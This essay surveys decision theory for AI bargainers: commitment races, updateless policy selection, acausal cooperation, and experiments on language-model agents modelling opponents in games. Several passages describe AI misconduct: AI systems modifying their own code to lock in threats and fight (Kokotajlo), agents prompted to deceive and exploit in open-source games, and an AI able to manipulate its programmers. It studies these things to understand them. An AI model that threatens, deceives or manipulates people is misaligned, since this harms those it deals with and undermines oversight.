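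This can work even if the agent predicts imperfectly. In the forum post's smaller version, the numbers may add up to at most 3, and each player in effect chooses between 1 and 2. Writing 1 gets the human $1 for certain. Writing 2 gets $2 if the agent foresees it and writes 1, and nothing if the agent expects a 1 and writes 2. If the agent is right with probability *p*, writing 2 is worth $2*p* on average, so the human should write 2 whenever the agent is right more than half the time.

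#### Is the problem fair?

A prize for agents who always pick the alphabetically first option would not test whether they make good decisions. Defenders of Newcomb's problem say it is different because the contents of the box depend only on what the agent will choose, not on how it chooses. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, a LessWrong discussion, questions whether this defence covers Drescher's version. If the predictor can predict only agents below a certain complexity, two agents who would both take one box might get different amounts.

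One commenter, who claims to have devised the division game that Soares and Fallenstein credit to Slepnev, replies that a problem deserves attention if it captures something about real bargaining. The commenter also sees no reason why a decision theory that does well on this problem must do worse on others. Another participant imagines a long series of rounds in which the predictor learns from earlier ones. The predictor would come to trust any agent that kept taking one box, regardless of its code.

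The second reply answers the charge of unfairness only for an agent with a track record. In a single encounter, a powerful agent gains nothing from being willing to take one box if the predictor can't tell that it is willing.

### Choosing a policy before using what one knows

The strong agent goes wrong by choosing after it has learned the prediction. An updateless agent instead follows the policy it would have chosen before learning what it now knows. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, illustrates this with a fair coin. If it lands heads, a stranger asks the agent for $100 and offers nothing in return. If it lands tails, the stranger pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent who has seen heads gains nothing by paying. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying is worth an average of

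$$\tfrac12(-100)+\tfrac12(1000)=450$$

An updateless agent therefore pays even after seeing heads. In Drescher's problem, it would compare the policy of taking one box whatever the simulation shows with the policy of taking both. It would choose the first, and a predictor that could follow this simple comparison would fill the box. In the division game, it might adopt a policy of writing 5 even when it foresees that the human will write 9. A human who knew this would write 5 as well.

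This works less well when the dangerous knowledge comes from the agent's own thinking. Suppose the stranger replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of π, treating an even digit as heads. An agent that hasn't computed the digit considers heads and tails equally likely and adopts the policy of paying. An agent that has already computed it and found it to be even sees only a loss of $100. The updateless agent in the division game has this weakness because it sets aside what it observes but still uses whatever it can deduce, including the human's number.

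An agent must think to compare policies, but it needs a cut-off, because if it thinks for too long, it learns information it should not use.

#### Demski's policy selection

Demski's proposal relies on a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. Suppose the agent has time to run it for *n* stages. It first stops at a much earlier stage *f*(*n*), such as the logarithm of *n*, and uses its rough beliefs at that point to choose the policy with the highest expected payoff:

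$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;E_{f(n)}\left[\,U \mid \text{the agent follows } \pi\,\right]$$

Here *U* is the agent's payoff, and a policy π is a program that takes the inductor's later, better beliefs and returns an action. The agent then runs the inductor to stage *n* and takes the action the chosen policy returns. It can still use the things it learns in between, but only in ways it approved before it learned them.

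If the predictor in Drescher's problem runs the inductor for *g*(*n*) stages, the method succeeds when *f*(*n*) is small enough compared with *g*(*n*). The agent then chooses its policy before it can work out the prediction, and the predictor has enough time to work out that choice. If the predictor fills the box whenever it thinks the agent is at least 95% likely to take one box, the best policy is to take one box just over 95% of the time, which earns about $1,000,050 on average. Bob's robot, in the lending example, exploited Alice's willingness to trust it in much the same way.

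Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it doesn't explain how to choose *f*. An earlier cut-off handles more problems, including ones where the dangerous fact is easy to compute, but the agent chooses its policy using cruder beliefs and takes longer to reach sensible ones. In a later comment, Demski warns that an AI system could make a serious mistake by ignoring too much, which might let imaginary beings influence what it does, or by taking too much into account, which might make it miss opportunities to cooperate.

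In the same discussion, Richard Ngo asked whether the agent could use an even earlier stage to decide how the early stage should choose. Soto answered that each added level gives more protection against learning too much, but leaves the first decision to a version of the agent that knows less. Soto thinks no general rule can set the cut-off, because an agent can't know exactly which information to avoid without having already thought about it.

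Demski leaves open what happens when two agents select policies this way, but expects the outcome to change dramatically if their cut-offs differ. In the division game, an agent that stopped early could settle on 9, expecting the other to work this out and adapt. Each agent would then want the earlier cut-off.

### The commitment race

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this contest in general terms, for agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards. They threaten others when they expect it to work and, unless they have a reputation to protect, give in to credible threats when resisting would be worse. If such an agent learns of another's commitment, it will adapt to it, so each wants to commit before learning what the others have done.

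"Before" here refers to what an agent knows, not to clock time. An agent that commits today without having studied its rival can still have the advantage over a rival that has existed for years, if the rival learns of the commitment while it is still free to respond.

In Chicken, suppose an agent can either commit now to going straight or first find out whether its rival has committed. Let *r* be the probability that the rival has not committed and will respond to what it learns. If the agent commits, it gets 4 when the rival swerves and 1 when they crash, so its expected payoff is 4*r* + 1(1 − *r*) = 1 + 3*r*. If it waits and finds that the rival has committed, it swerves and gets 2. Suppose that two agents who both wait agree to swerve and get 3 each. The expected payoff from waiting is then 3*r* + 2(1 − *r*) = 2 + *r*, so committing is better whenever *r* is above one half. If two agents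 each think the other will probably wait, both will commit and they will crash.

A worse crash makes waiting more attractive. If a crash gave each agent −10 instead of 1, an agent would have to be more than 92% sure that its rival had not yet committed before committing itself. Even then, two overconfident agents could both commit and crash.

#### A war between two ideas of fairness

This can happen even if neither agent is greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet, discover the difference and are locked into all-out war.

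Suppose two systems have 100 units of computing power to divide, and one could use all 100 while the other could use at most 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them 50 units each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, in this case two thirds, or about 67 units for the first system and 33 for the second. If the first has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the second to the Nash solution, they will demand about 117 units between them, and each will see the other's demand as unfair.

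Kokotajlo argues that even capable systems might not notice this danger in time to choose better commitments, because the race encourages them to commit before they have thought enough. All the agents would benefit if everyone learned more first, but each benefits by committing a little earlier than the rest.

Kokotajlo also gives reasons why AI systems might be more prone to this than people. They could bind themselves by changing their own code and might find it easier to prove that they had done so. Some would be hard to retaliate against, and concern for their reputation might not restrain them. People are partly protected by being bad at keeping such resolutions. Kokotajlo gives the example of a toddler who used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but who could not bind herself to doing it. Kokotajlo does not predict that disastrous commitments will be the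 usual outcome and is not certain that the problem is a big one.

### Whether better reasoning would end the race

Updateless agents can still make incompatible commitments. An updateless agent may not need to hurry, because it can commit later to whatever it would have been wise to commit to earlier, while ignoring anything that would weaken its position. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent careless commitments, such as one made by an agent that hadn't thought of a fairer division. But two updateless agents that ignore each other's demands are like two drivers playing chicken who cannot see each other. Each driver goes straight if they initially believe the other will probably swerve, and nothing prevents both from believing this.

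Soto thinks the difficulty is unavoidable. An agent cannot learn everything and then decide what to ignore, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned, and others could exploit this. It also cannot stay safe by not looking at its rival's move, because even thinking about the rival's incentives reveals something about what the rival will do. Every agent therefore has to weigh the usefulness of knowledge against the bargaining power it may lose by having it.

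An agent that gives all the weight to bargaining power relies on its initial beliefs being right. It gains a lot if its rivals turn out to be timid, but is stuck with a bad commitment if they do not. An agent that always adapts avoids destructive conflict, but others can repeatedly exploit it. Soto sees no clear reason why competition would eliminate one kind rather than the other, since conflict could ruin the first and exploitation could gradually impoverish the second.

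Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, expects superintelligent systems to be clever enough to coordinate anyway. Soto agrees that such systems will probably solve many problems that look impossible to people. But their rivals would be equally sophisticated, so coordination would get harder as they got better at it. Soto thinks there is a less than 50% chance that most superintelligences would converge on one way of handling these commitments and coordinate easily.

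#### Never rewarding a threat

Another proposed solution is for an agent to refuse every threat, so that nobody has a reason to make one. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the idea with a researcher who can predict an AI agent that trades on the stock market. She has written a virus that will cost them both at least $150 million unless the agent pays her $100 million within a day, and she will release it only if she is quite sure that the agent will pay. Once she has released it, paying is cheaper than refusing, so a causal agent pays. She foresees this and releases the virus, which she would not do if the agent were the kind that refuses.

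The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects to a theory by Yudkowsky and Soares that recommends refusing to give in to such threats. He accepts that being known as someone who refuses can be an advantage, but denies that this makes refusal the rational choice for a person who already faces the threat and will be worse off for refusing.

DiGiovanni raises a different problem, which matters even to someone who thinks refusal is rational. A policy of refusing deters only those who take it into account before making their threats. The agent committed to refusing without waiting to see what others would do, and a threatener may likewise have committed to carrying out her threats because she expected most agents to give in.

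For example, suppose the researcher had to set up the virus's release before she could study this particular agent. If it pays, she gains $100 million, and if it refuses, she loses $150 million. With a probability *q* that it will pay, releasing the virus is worth, in millions of dollars,

$$100q-150(1-q)=250q-150$$

This is positive if *q* is above 60%. If she believes that most trading agents would pay, she will release the virus, and an agent that refuses will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. Its policy may still be good on average, since it deters everyone who checks first, but it can't deter a researcher who releases the virus before she knows about the policy.

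If all capable agents could be expected to reason alike, the researcher would know that the agent would refuse, and the mistake would be unlikely. DiGiovanni doubts that they would reason alike, because two agents might accept the same theory of rational choice but approximate it differently, or have learned to bargain against different opponents. They might also acquire enough power to fight over high stakes before becoming very good at bargaining. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because a fair demand is less risky than an aggressive one, but criticizes people who treat this as guaranteed.

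#### Committing before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), disputes that agents need to hurry. It argues that an agent only has to commit before it simulates its rivals, and that it can delay simulating them for as long as it likes. The agent must also not become too complicated for anyone to simulate. While it waits, it can work out what a sensible rival would demand and make a compatible demand before simulating its actual rivals.

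The post also proposes a way to keep small disagreements from becoming disasters. Suppose each of two agents has committed to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other gets above 49%, and then a further half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. If both end up with a share *x*, then

$$x = 49-\tfrac12(51-x), \qquad \text{so } x=47$$

They lose 6% of the pie between them instead of all of it. But larger disagreements destroy much more. If both demanded 60% under the same kind of rule, each would get only 20%. The proposal therefore depends on the agents guessing each other's demands fairly accurately without simulating each other.

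Within four days, the post's author had found a possibly fatal flaw. Some rivals may have committed themselves without considering how anyone would respond. Resisting them is pointless, because their decision didn't depend on whether anyone would resist. An agent would therefore do better to make an exception and give in to such rivals. But then committing without thinking benefits those who do it, and the race to commit first could start again.

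A commenter suggested an answer that the author thought might be right. If people turned themselves into rocks to take advantage of this exception, others would begin to suspect every rock and refuse its demands. Refusing would punish people for having become rocks. The answer works only if people deciding whether to become rocks can foresee this suspicion, at least roughly. The author at first doubted that a simple mind could do this when facing a much more complex one, but conceded that parts of the complex mind's reasoning might be simple enough to anticipate.

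### AI systems that influence each other without contact

The human in the division game influences the agent without sending it anything. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) calls such interactions acausal, meaning that agents influence each other without communicating or otherwise acting on each other. A setting is mixed-motive if the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. LessWrong's *Acausal trade* defines acausal trade as two agents each benefiting by predicting what the other wants and doing it, possibly without direct evidence that the other exists. Prediction makes acausal interactions possible, and Chan thinks they could matter a great deal.

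The simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same program. A causal agent treats the other copy's choice as fixed and defects, so with the payoffs used earlier, both copies get 1. But identical programs in identical situations do the same thing, so cooperating would have given each of them 3. Cooperating still does better when the match is imperfect. If two agents choose the same action 90% of the time, cooperators average 2.7 and defectors 1.3.

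Current language models respond to this kind of similarity. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy of themselves, so their cooperation depended on the correlation rather than the other player's identity. The study also suggests that a predictor could learn much about these models without simulating them. After observing only five to ten decisions, a simple method accounted for about half of the variation in their behaviour in new scenarios.

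Expecting others to reason alike can also make a model vulnerable. Chan, commenting on other experiments in which models had shown this kind of cooperation, pointed out that different models need more than a willingness to cooperate in order to succeed at it. They may also need advanced abilities. Without these, a model that assumes others will reciprocate could cooperate while they defect. Chan saw some evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5 was vulnerable in this way. The human who writes 9 takes a similar risk, since the agent may predict poorly.

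Training can also push models towards causal reasoning. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Defecting scores higher against any given mix of opponents, so the training favoured attempts in which the model reasoned causally and defected. Afterwards, its answers to abstract questions were also more sympathetic to causal decision theory. If this preference carried over to bargaining, the model would adapt to whatever commitments it learned about, and agents that do this have the most to gain from committing early.

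## What language-model agents do when they model their opponents

A language model usually writes out its reasoning before it makes a move in a game, so researchers can check whether it tried to predict the other player. They can also ask it for a prediction or give it one. The results are easy to misread because some studies measure an agent's own payoff, others the players' joint payoff, and others how often the players cooperate.

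These measures can move in opposite directions. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from Press and Dyson's examples, a lone defector gets 5. Against an opponent who cooperates at random half the time, an agent averages 1.5 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Switching to defection doubles the agent's own payoff but lowers the pair's joint payoff from 5.5 to 3.5.

### Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma tournaments

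*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments that used these payoffs. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played one another and classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. After each round, a match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending, depending on the tournament. Each tournament had five phases, and agents that scored well became more common from one phase to the next.

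The models gave a short explanation for each move, almost 32,000 in all. Two language models then read a random tenth of the explanations and judged whether each one contained a hypothesis about the opponent. The table shows how often the players cooperated, using only the cases where both judges agreed.

| Player and chance of the match ending | Cooperation when the explanation modelled the opponent | Cooperation when it did not |
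|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 10% | 86.11% of 216 | 100% of 27 |
| OpenAI, 25% | 95.93% of 270 | 100% of 44 |
| Google, 10% | 82.83% of 198 | 94.12% of 17 |
| Google, 25% | 73.68% of 57 | 100% of 13 |
| Google, 75% | 2.27% of 44 | 0% of 103 |

The models cooperated less when they modelled their opponents, except in very short matches. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that thinking about an opponent draws a model's attention to the possibility of defection and exploitation.

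This is only a correlation, because nobody controlled when the models modelled their opponents. First moves may explain part of it. A player has no history to interpret in the first round, and one that opens by cooperating adds a case of cooperation without modelling. Consistent with this, OpenAI's models discussed the opponent in 75.3% of explanations overall but in about 87% of those from the second round on.

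The opponent's defections are a less likely explanation, because both companies' models were slightly less likely to model an opponent who had just defected. But modelling was associated with retaliation. After an opponent defected, OpenAI's models defected in return 76.2% of the time if they had modelled the opponent and never if they had not, although only about 23 cases involved no modelling.

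It is also unclear how much the agents modelled their opponents. One judge counted only explicit guesses about the opponent's strategy as modelling, while the other counted any reasoning based on past moves, such as "they cooperated, so I will".

#### What the tournaments say about payoffs

Payne and Alloui-Cros do not report separate payoffs for moves made with and without modelling. Cooperating less may have been better in some matches. In one, Google's Gemini identified that its opponent was alternating between cooperation and defection regardless of what Gemini did, and it correctly defected.

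The clearest evidence about payoffs comes from a conventional program that competed in the tournaments. It estimated which of four simple strategies its opponent was using and played the best response to the most likely one. In a tournament with a 10% chance of ending, it grew from 2 to 7 of the 24 agents, more than any other strategy. It also tied with Gemini for first place in a tournament made up mostly of language models.

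The same program died out when matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round. Gemini grew from 2 agents to 16 in that tournament by always defecting, and usually didn't mention its opponent. Matches that last about 1.3 rounds on average leave little time or reason to learn about an opponent. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and had disappeared by the third phase. These results are suggestive at best, since each tournament ran only once and used small models that newer ones have since replaced.

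### Reasoning that lowers cooperation without any modelling

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models that answer directly with models that reason at length first. Each model played 100 single-round games of the prisoner's dilemma.

| Company | Cooperation without extended reasoning | Cooperation with it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 95% | 16% |
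| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version) | 96% | 3% |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 3% | 0% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking) | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4o and o1 also played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. Players can contribute points to a shared pot, which the game doubles and divides equally among all four players. Each point contributed therefore returns two points to the group but only half a point to the contributor.

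Groups of only GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of only o1, a reasoning model. In mixed groups, o1 players earned more than GPT-4o players, but the group's total earnings fell as the number of o1 players rose.

None of this requires opponent modelling, because keeping one's points in a single public goods game, like defecting in a single prisoner's dilemma, is better whatever the others do. When o1 had other players' behaviour to respond to, it contributed more as it played with GPT-4o, but GPT-4o contributed less, and this decline outweighed o1's increase.

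### When deeper reasoning stops partners from coordinating

In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) controlled how deeply each agent modelled its partner. All the agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B. Zero-order agents made no prediction about their partner, and higher-order agents assumed their partner reasoned exactly one order below them.

In the simplest task, two agents each choose A or B for 15 rounds. Each gets 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match, so an agent can earn at most 75. Suppose both have just chosen A, and each remembers only the last round.

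| Agent | What it expects its partner to do | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-order | Makes no prediction, and reacts to the partner's last choice, A | B |
| First-order | Switch to B | A |
| Second-order | Stay with A | B |

Two first-order agents each wait for the other to switch, so they choose A forever. Two zero-order agents both switch, match again, and keep switching together. A second-order agent behaves like a zero-order one here, so pairing the two also fails. A pair succeeds only if exactly one of its members is a first-order agent.

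Mu and colleagues call two agents "aligned" when their orders are one apart, so agents of equal order are misaligned. The table gives average results for this game, for a task in which two agents must pass each other in a narrow grid, and for the cooking game Overcooked. In the last two tasks, fewer steps are better, and the agents fail if they reach the step limit.

| Orders of the two agents | Choice game, points out of 75 | Narrow grid, steps (limit 30) | Overcooked, steps (limit 100) |
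|---|---|---|---|
| Zero and zero | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| First and first | 0 | 30 | 96 |
| Second and second | 0 | 30 | 84 |
| Zero and second | 0 | 30 | 95–99 |
| Zero and first | 75 | 7–8 | 44 |
| First and second | 75 | 7–8 | 49–51 |

With a zero-order partner, raising an agent from first-order to second-order reasoning reduces the points in the choice game from 75 to 0. The agents want the same outcome, and neither exploits the other. The points are lost because the second-order agent plans for a partner that reasons more deeply than its actual partner does.

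The effect weakens when there are more ways to succeed. Mu and colleagues added a third option to the choice game and made the models' choices more random. Misaligned pairs then averaged between 35 and 66 points and aligned pairs between 47 and 74, so some misaligned pairs did better than some aligned ones.

#### An agent that adjusts its depth

The proposed solution is an agent that estimates how deeply its partner reasons. Before each move, the agent predicts what a zero-order, first-order and second-order partner would do. It then chooses the action that fits the prediction for whichever order has been most accurate so far. With partners of fixed order, this agent scored between 70 and 75 in the choice game and finished the Overcooked task in 44 to 52 steps on average.

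But two copies of this agent scored 0 when they played the choice game together. They start alike, see the same failures and revise their estimates in the same way, so they keep making the same choice. A second version picks among the three predictions at random, giving more weight to those with better records. Two copies of it averaged 68 points with one round of memory, because the random picks soon led them to act differently.

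So the remedy for reasoning too much about a partner was a different kind of modelling, estimating how the partner reasons. An agent that can't make this estimate would do best here with first-order reasoning, which works with zero-order and second-order partners but fails with another first-order agent.

### Whether a good result shows a good model

An agent can win without predicting its opponent accurately. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) measured winning and prediction separately by having language models play hide and seek against programs like the simulated players of Devaine and colleagues. In each of a match's 50 rounds, both players pick one of two options. The seeker wins a point from the hider if the picks match and loses one to the hider if they don't. The researchers know the exact probability that a program will pick each option, so they can compare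 a model's forecast with it.

Training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of good moves raised its average score against a second-order program from −13.5 to +2.3 a match as seeker, and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. A version that was also trained to write out its reasoning about the opponent improved too, but on a small set of recorded games its forecasts had more than twice the squared error of always guessing 50% (0.131 versus 0.052).

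This is possible because only part of a forecast matters in such a simple game. A seeker makes the same choice whether it gives an option a 51% or a 99% chance. The learned habits also did not carry over reliably to a new opponent. Against GPT-5.4, a version trained only on moves averaged +1.9 as seeker but −14.7 as hider.

#### Giving a model the right information

Xie and colleagues also varied what GPT-5.4 knew about its opponent by showing it the same 54 recorded situations twice. The first time, it had to estimate what the opponent expected it to do, and the second time, they told it what the opponent actually expected.

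| | With GPT-5.4's own estimate | With the true expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in forecasting the opponent's choice | 0.043 | 0.015 |
| Chose the better action | 66.7% | 96.3% |

GPT-5.4 could use good information about its opponent but had trouble inferring it. In a larger test, its own estimates of the opponent's expectations were less accurate than a constant guess.

Good's theorem would lead us to expect this improvement, since the opponents in recorded games cannot react to being better understood. Hide and seek is also zero-sum, so even an opponent who knew about the extra information could not make it harmful in equilibrium. The experiment therefore shows the direct benefit of a better model but leaves out the opponent's reaction, which makes foresight harmful in Chicken.

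In live games, models had to either choose a move directly or first state the opponent's likely strategy, predict its next move and work out the best reply. Against a second-order program, the extra steps raised GPT-5.4's score as hider by 9.0 points a match (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 14.1). Its score as seeker rose by 1.7 points, which could easily be chance.

With the extra steps, the older Qwen2.5-32B scored 26.8 points lower as seeker and 31.9 points lower as hider against a program that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones. The games with and without these steps also differed in their prompts and software, so the steps may not be the whole cause. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that asking a model for a prediction will help it.

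#### Predicting people and hidden opponents

Tests with people leave a similar gap. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, point out that a negotiating assistant can get a good deal without predicting the other person correctly. They checked every experiment in 25 papers on language models. None had a model forecast how a real person would respond to a move chosen by the system or the researchers, and then compared the forecast with the actual response. They also describe an earlier tutoring study in which better predictions of learners' responses went with a less successful teaching policy.

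Other tests suggest that many models are poor at identifying their opponents. In *SocialGym* (2026), nine out of ten models did no reliably better than random choice at this in at least one of six games with hidden roles. Some also gave away secrets. In the game Chameleon, all players but one know a secret word and try not to reveal it to the player who doesn't. GPT-5-mini named the word during discussion in 70% of its games, and GPT-4o did so in 96%.

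### Prompting models to think about the other side

Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, ran 2,700 ultimatum games with six models. The proposer and the responder had up to five rounds to agree on how to divide $10, and both got nothing if they failed. The prompts told each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless. Some prompts also asked the agent to think step by step, and others asked it to examine its own beliefs and goals, infer the other agent's, or do both.

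The main outcome was how closely the agents matched the behaviour expected of people with the same attitude. For example, a greedy proposer should ask for at least 70% of the money and a selfless one for at most 30%. This differs from payoff, because a selfless proposer who asks for half departs from the expected behaviour but earns more if the responder accepts.

Inferring the other agent's beliefs and goals brought opening proposals 0.16 closer to the norm, on the study's scale of deviation, than ordinary step-by-step reasoning did. But prompts that asked for no reasoning also brought proposals 0.14 closer than step-by-step reasoning, so modelling the other side added very little. Considering both sides gave the best results for acceptances but did worse than step-by-step reasoning for rejections.

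Even these differences are uncertain. When Yadav and colleagues repeated the analysis to account for related games having similar results, most effects of the reasoning methods did not hold up. The instructions about greed and fairness had more robust effects. The study therefore gives little reason to think that prompted theory of mind makes a bargainer stronger or weaker.

### Models that write and read programs

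An agent that can read its opponent's code has better evidence than one that sees only past moves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models can understand such code. They gave the models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent who always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84.2% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

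Agents based on the language model Kimi K2 then wrote programs to play for them. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds. Before writing a new program, an agent could read the one its opponent had used in the previous stage. The programs could also read each other's code while they played. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceit or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

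The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also became simpler, as agents replaced code analysis with rules similar to tit-for-tat. But the agents still modelled each other. A language model that compared successive programs classified only 9.9% of the later ones as showing no reaction to the opponent's previous program. Much of the modelling had moved from the programs to the agents that wrote them, so a simple program did not mean that its agent ignored the opponent.

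Somewhat reassuringly, deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often but did not earn substantially more than those opponents. All three kinds of agent generally did best with a cooperative partner. When the researchers simulated evolution from these payoffs, populations in the prisoner's dilemma could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents. In a second game, where players collect coloured coins and can take coins meant for each other, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over.

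These experiments show that language models can understand an opponent's program and respond to it. They do not show how much that ability helps, because there was no comparison group of agents that could not read code.

### Strategies that ignore the other player

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) compared strategies that respond to the other player with strategies that do not. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally or takes them all. The recipient has no say. But each player's strategy is a short document in plain English, and the dictator's decision can depend on the recipient's document.

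Each of nine strategies played every strategy, including itself, in both roles. In each game, Claude Opus 4.6 read the two documents and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Because additional units are worth less to a player who already has many, *v* units give a payoff of ln(1 + *v*), where ln is the natural logarithm. Sharing therefore gives each player ln 31 (about 3.43), while taking everything gives the dictator ln 61 (about 4.11) and the recipient nothing.

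| Strategy | What it does as dictator | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Shares with anyone who would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Shares with cooperators, but not with those who share with everyone | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Treats others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.65 |
| Generous | Always shares | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Always takes | 40.43 |

All seven strategies that considered the recipient's document outscored the two that ignored it. Those two were also weakly dominated, meaning that another strategy did at least as well against every opponent and better against some.

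Selfish received a share from only one strategy, Generous. A dictator earns an extra 0.68 by taking from a recipient, but a recipient who is refused a share loses 3.43, about five times as much. Selfish gained a little in each encounter as dictator, but it lost much more as recipient because the others could read what it would do.

Selfish is as visibly committed as the car with a rock on its gas pedal in Chicken, but it fails because the other players have no reason to give in. A driver who doesn't swerve for that car crashes, whereas a dictator who refuses to share with Selfish keeps 4.11 instead of 3.43. Visible inflexibility helps a player only if resisting it is worse for the others than yielding. Ignoring the opponent also worked better in the 2013 source-code tournament, though largely by luck.

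The advantage of conditional strategies depends on the other entrants and on how the judge interprets them. Glass notes that no strategy can be best against every conceivable opponent, because an opponent could be written to single it out. When two copies of Mirror meet, each shares if the other would, so mutual sharing and mutual taking fit their rules equally well. Claude, as judge, chose sharing, so the outcome depended on the judge as well as the strategy. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each agreed with at least 78 of Claude's 81 decisions. All three models were interpreting written strategies and had no payoffs of their own to maximise.

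### A missing experiment

None of these studies tests deliberate ignorance as a strategy. Payne and Alloui-Cros observed whether models discussed their opponents, but the opponents never learned whether the models had done so. Mu and colleagues limited the agents' depth of reasoning, but only in games where both players wanted the same result. Xie and colleagues added and removed information about opponents that could not respond to the change. In the games with visible programs or strategies, no player could publicly refuse to read the other's.

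Researchers could test this directly by repeating the Copenhagen demand game with language models, including the versions with open and secret refusals. They would need to record both each agent's payoff and the number of failed deals, since a refusal that improves one agent's share might also lead to more incompatible demands. A second version could let an agent decline to read its opponent's code, which would test limited opponent modelling more directly than hiding a single move.

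The choice of opponent would matter as much as the choice of agent. An agent would gain nothing by refusing to model an opponent that demands half regardless of what it knows about the agent. GPT-4o mini was similarly unresponsive when it kept cooperating even though matches were nearly certain to end.

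## Whether limited modelling can be made robust

An AI system that deliberately limited its modelling of others would meet opponents who doubt the limit, probe it or copy it. A robust limit should therefore pass four tests:

1. Others can verify it.
2. The agent does not gain by breaking it secretly.
3. Two agents with the same limit can meet without disaster.
4. The limit does not leave the agent open to exploitation.

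The worse a clash would be, the less verification a limit on modelling needs. Suppose a driver in Chicken announces that she will go straight without looking, but her rival thinks there is a probability *s* that she will look after all, and swerve if he goes straight. Going straight gives him 4 if she swerves and 1 if they crash, so its expected value is 4*s* + 1(1 − *s*) = 1 + 3*s*. Swerving gives him 2, so he swerves as long as *s* is below one third. If a crash gave him −10 instead of 1, he would swerve as long as *s* was below 6/7.

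He does need some evidence that depends on what she will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) studies players who submit programs to act for them, where each program receives some information about the other. A player has "undetectable deviations" if she can always swap her program for one that looks the same to her opponent but takes whatever action she likes. If both players can do this, and neither picks a program at random, the only equilibrium outcomes are the pure Nash equilibria of the original game, because each player can submit a lookalike that plays her best response without changing what her opponent does. Testing a program on sample inputs does not solve the problem, because the program can behave differently on every input outside the sample.

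The second test is hard to pass because, by Good's theorem, looking without others knowing never lowers an agent's expected payoff. If the rival swerves 95% of the time, a driver who goes straight without looking averages 3.85. A driver who looks first averages 3.90, because it can avoid crashing the other 5% of the time. So a limit passes only if the agent can't break it or would see nothing useful by breaking it.

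Chicken also shows why the third test matters. Two drivers who both ignore each other and go straight get 1 each. Suppose a fraction *p* of all drivers do this, while the rest look and swerve for anyone who is going straight. When two drivers who look meet, they agree to swerve together and get 3 each. The drivers who ignore others average 4 − 3*p*, and the drivers who look average 3 − *p*. Ignoring others therefore gives the higher average until half the drivers do it, when everyone averages 2.5. They would all get 3 if everyone looked. If a crash is worth −10 instead of 1, ignoring others stops spreading at one driver in 13, and the average falls only to 2.92.

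As for exploitation, an automaton that always swerves has a limit that anyone can verify, but only its opponents profit from it.

### An agent that cannot model minds

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in an online guide to AI alignment associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user (a "genie") and models minds only in ways its designers have approved. It could still understand materials and technology extremely well. Most reasons for building such a system have little to do with bargaining. For example, a system with no detailed model of its programmers would be less able to manipulate them.

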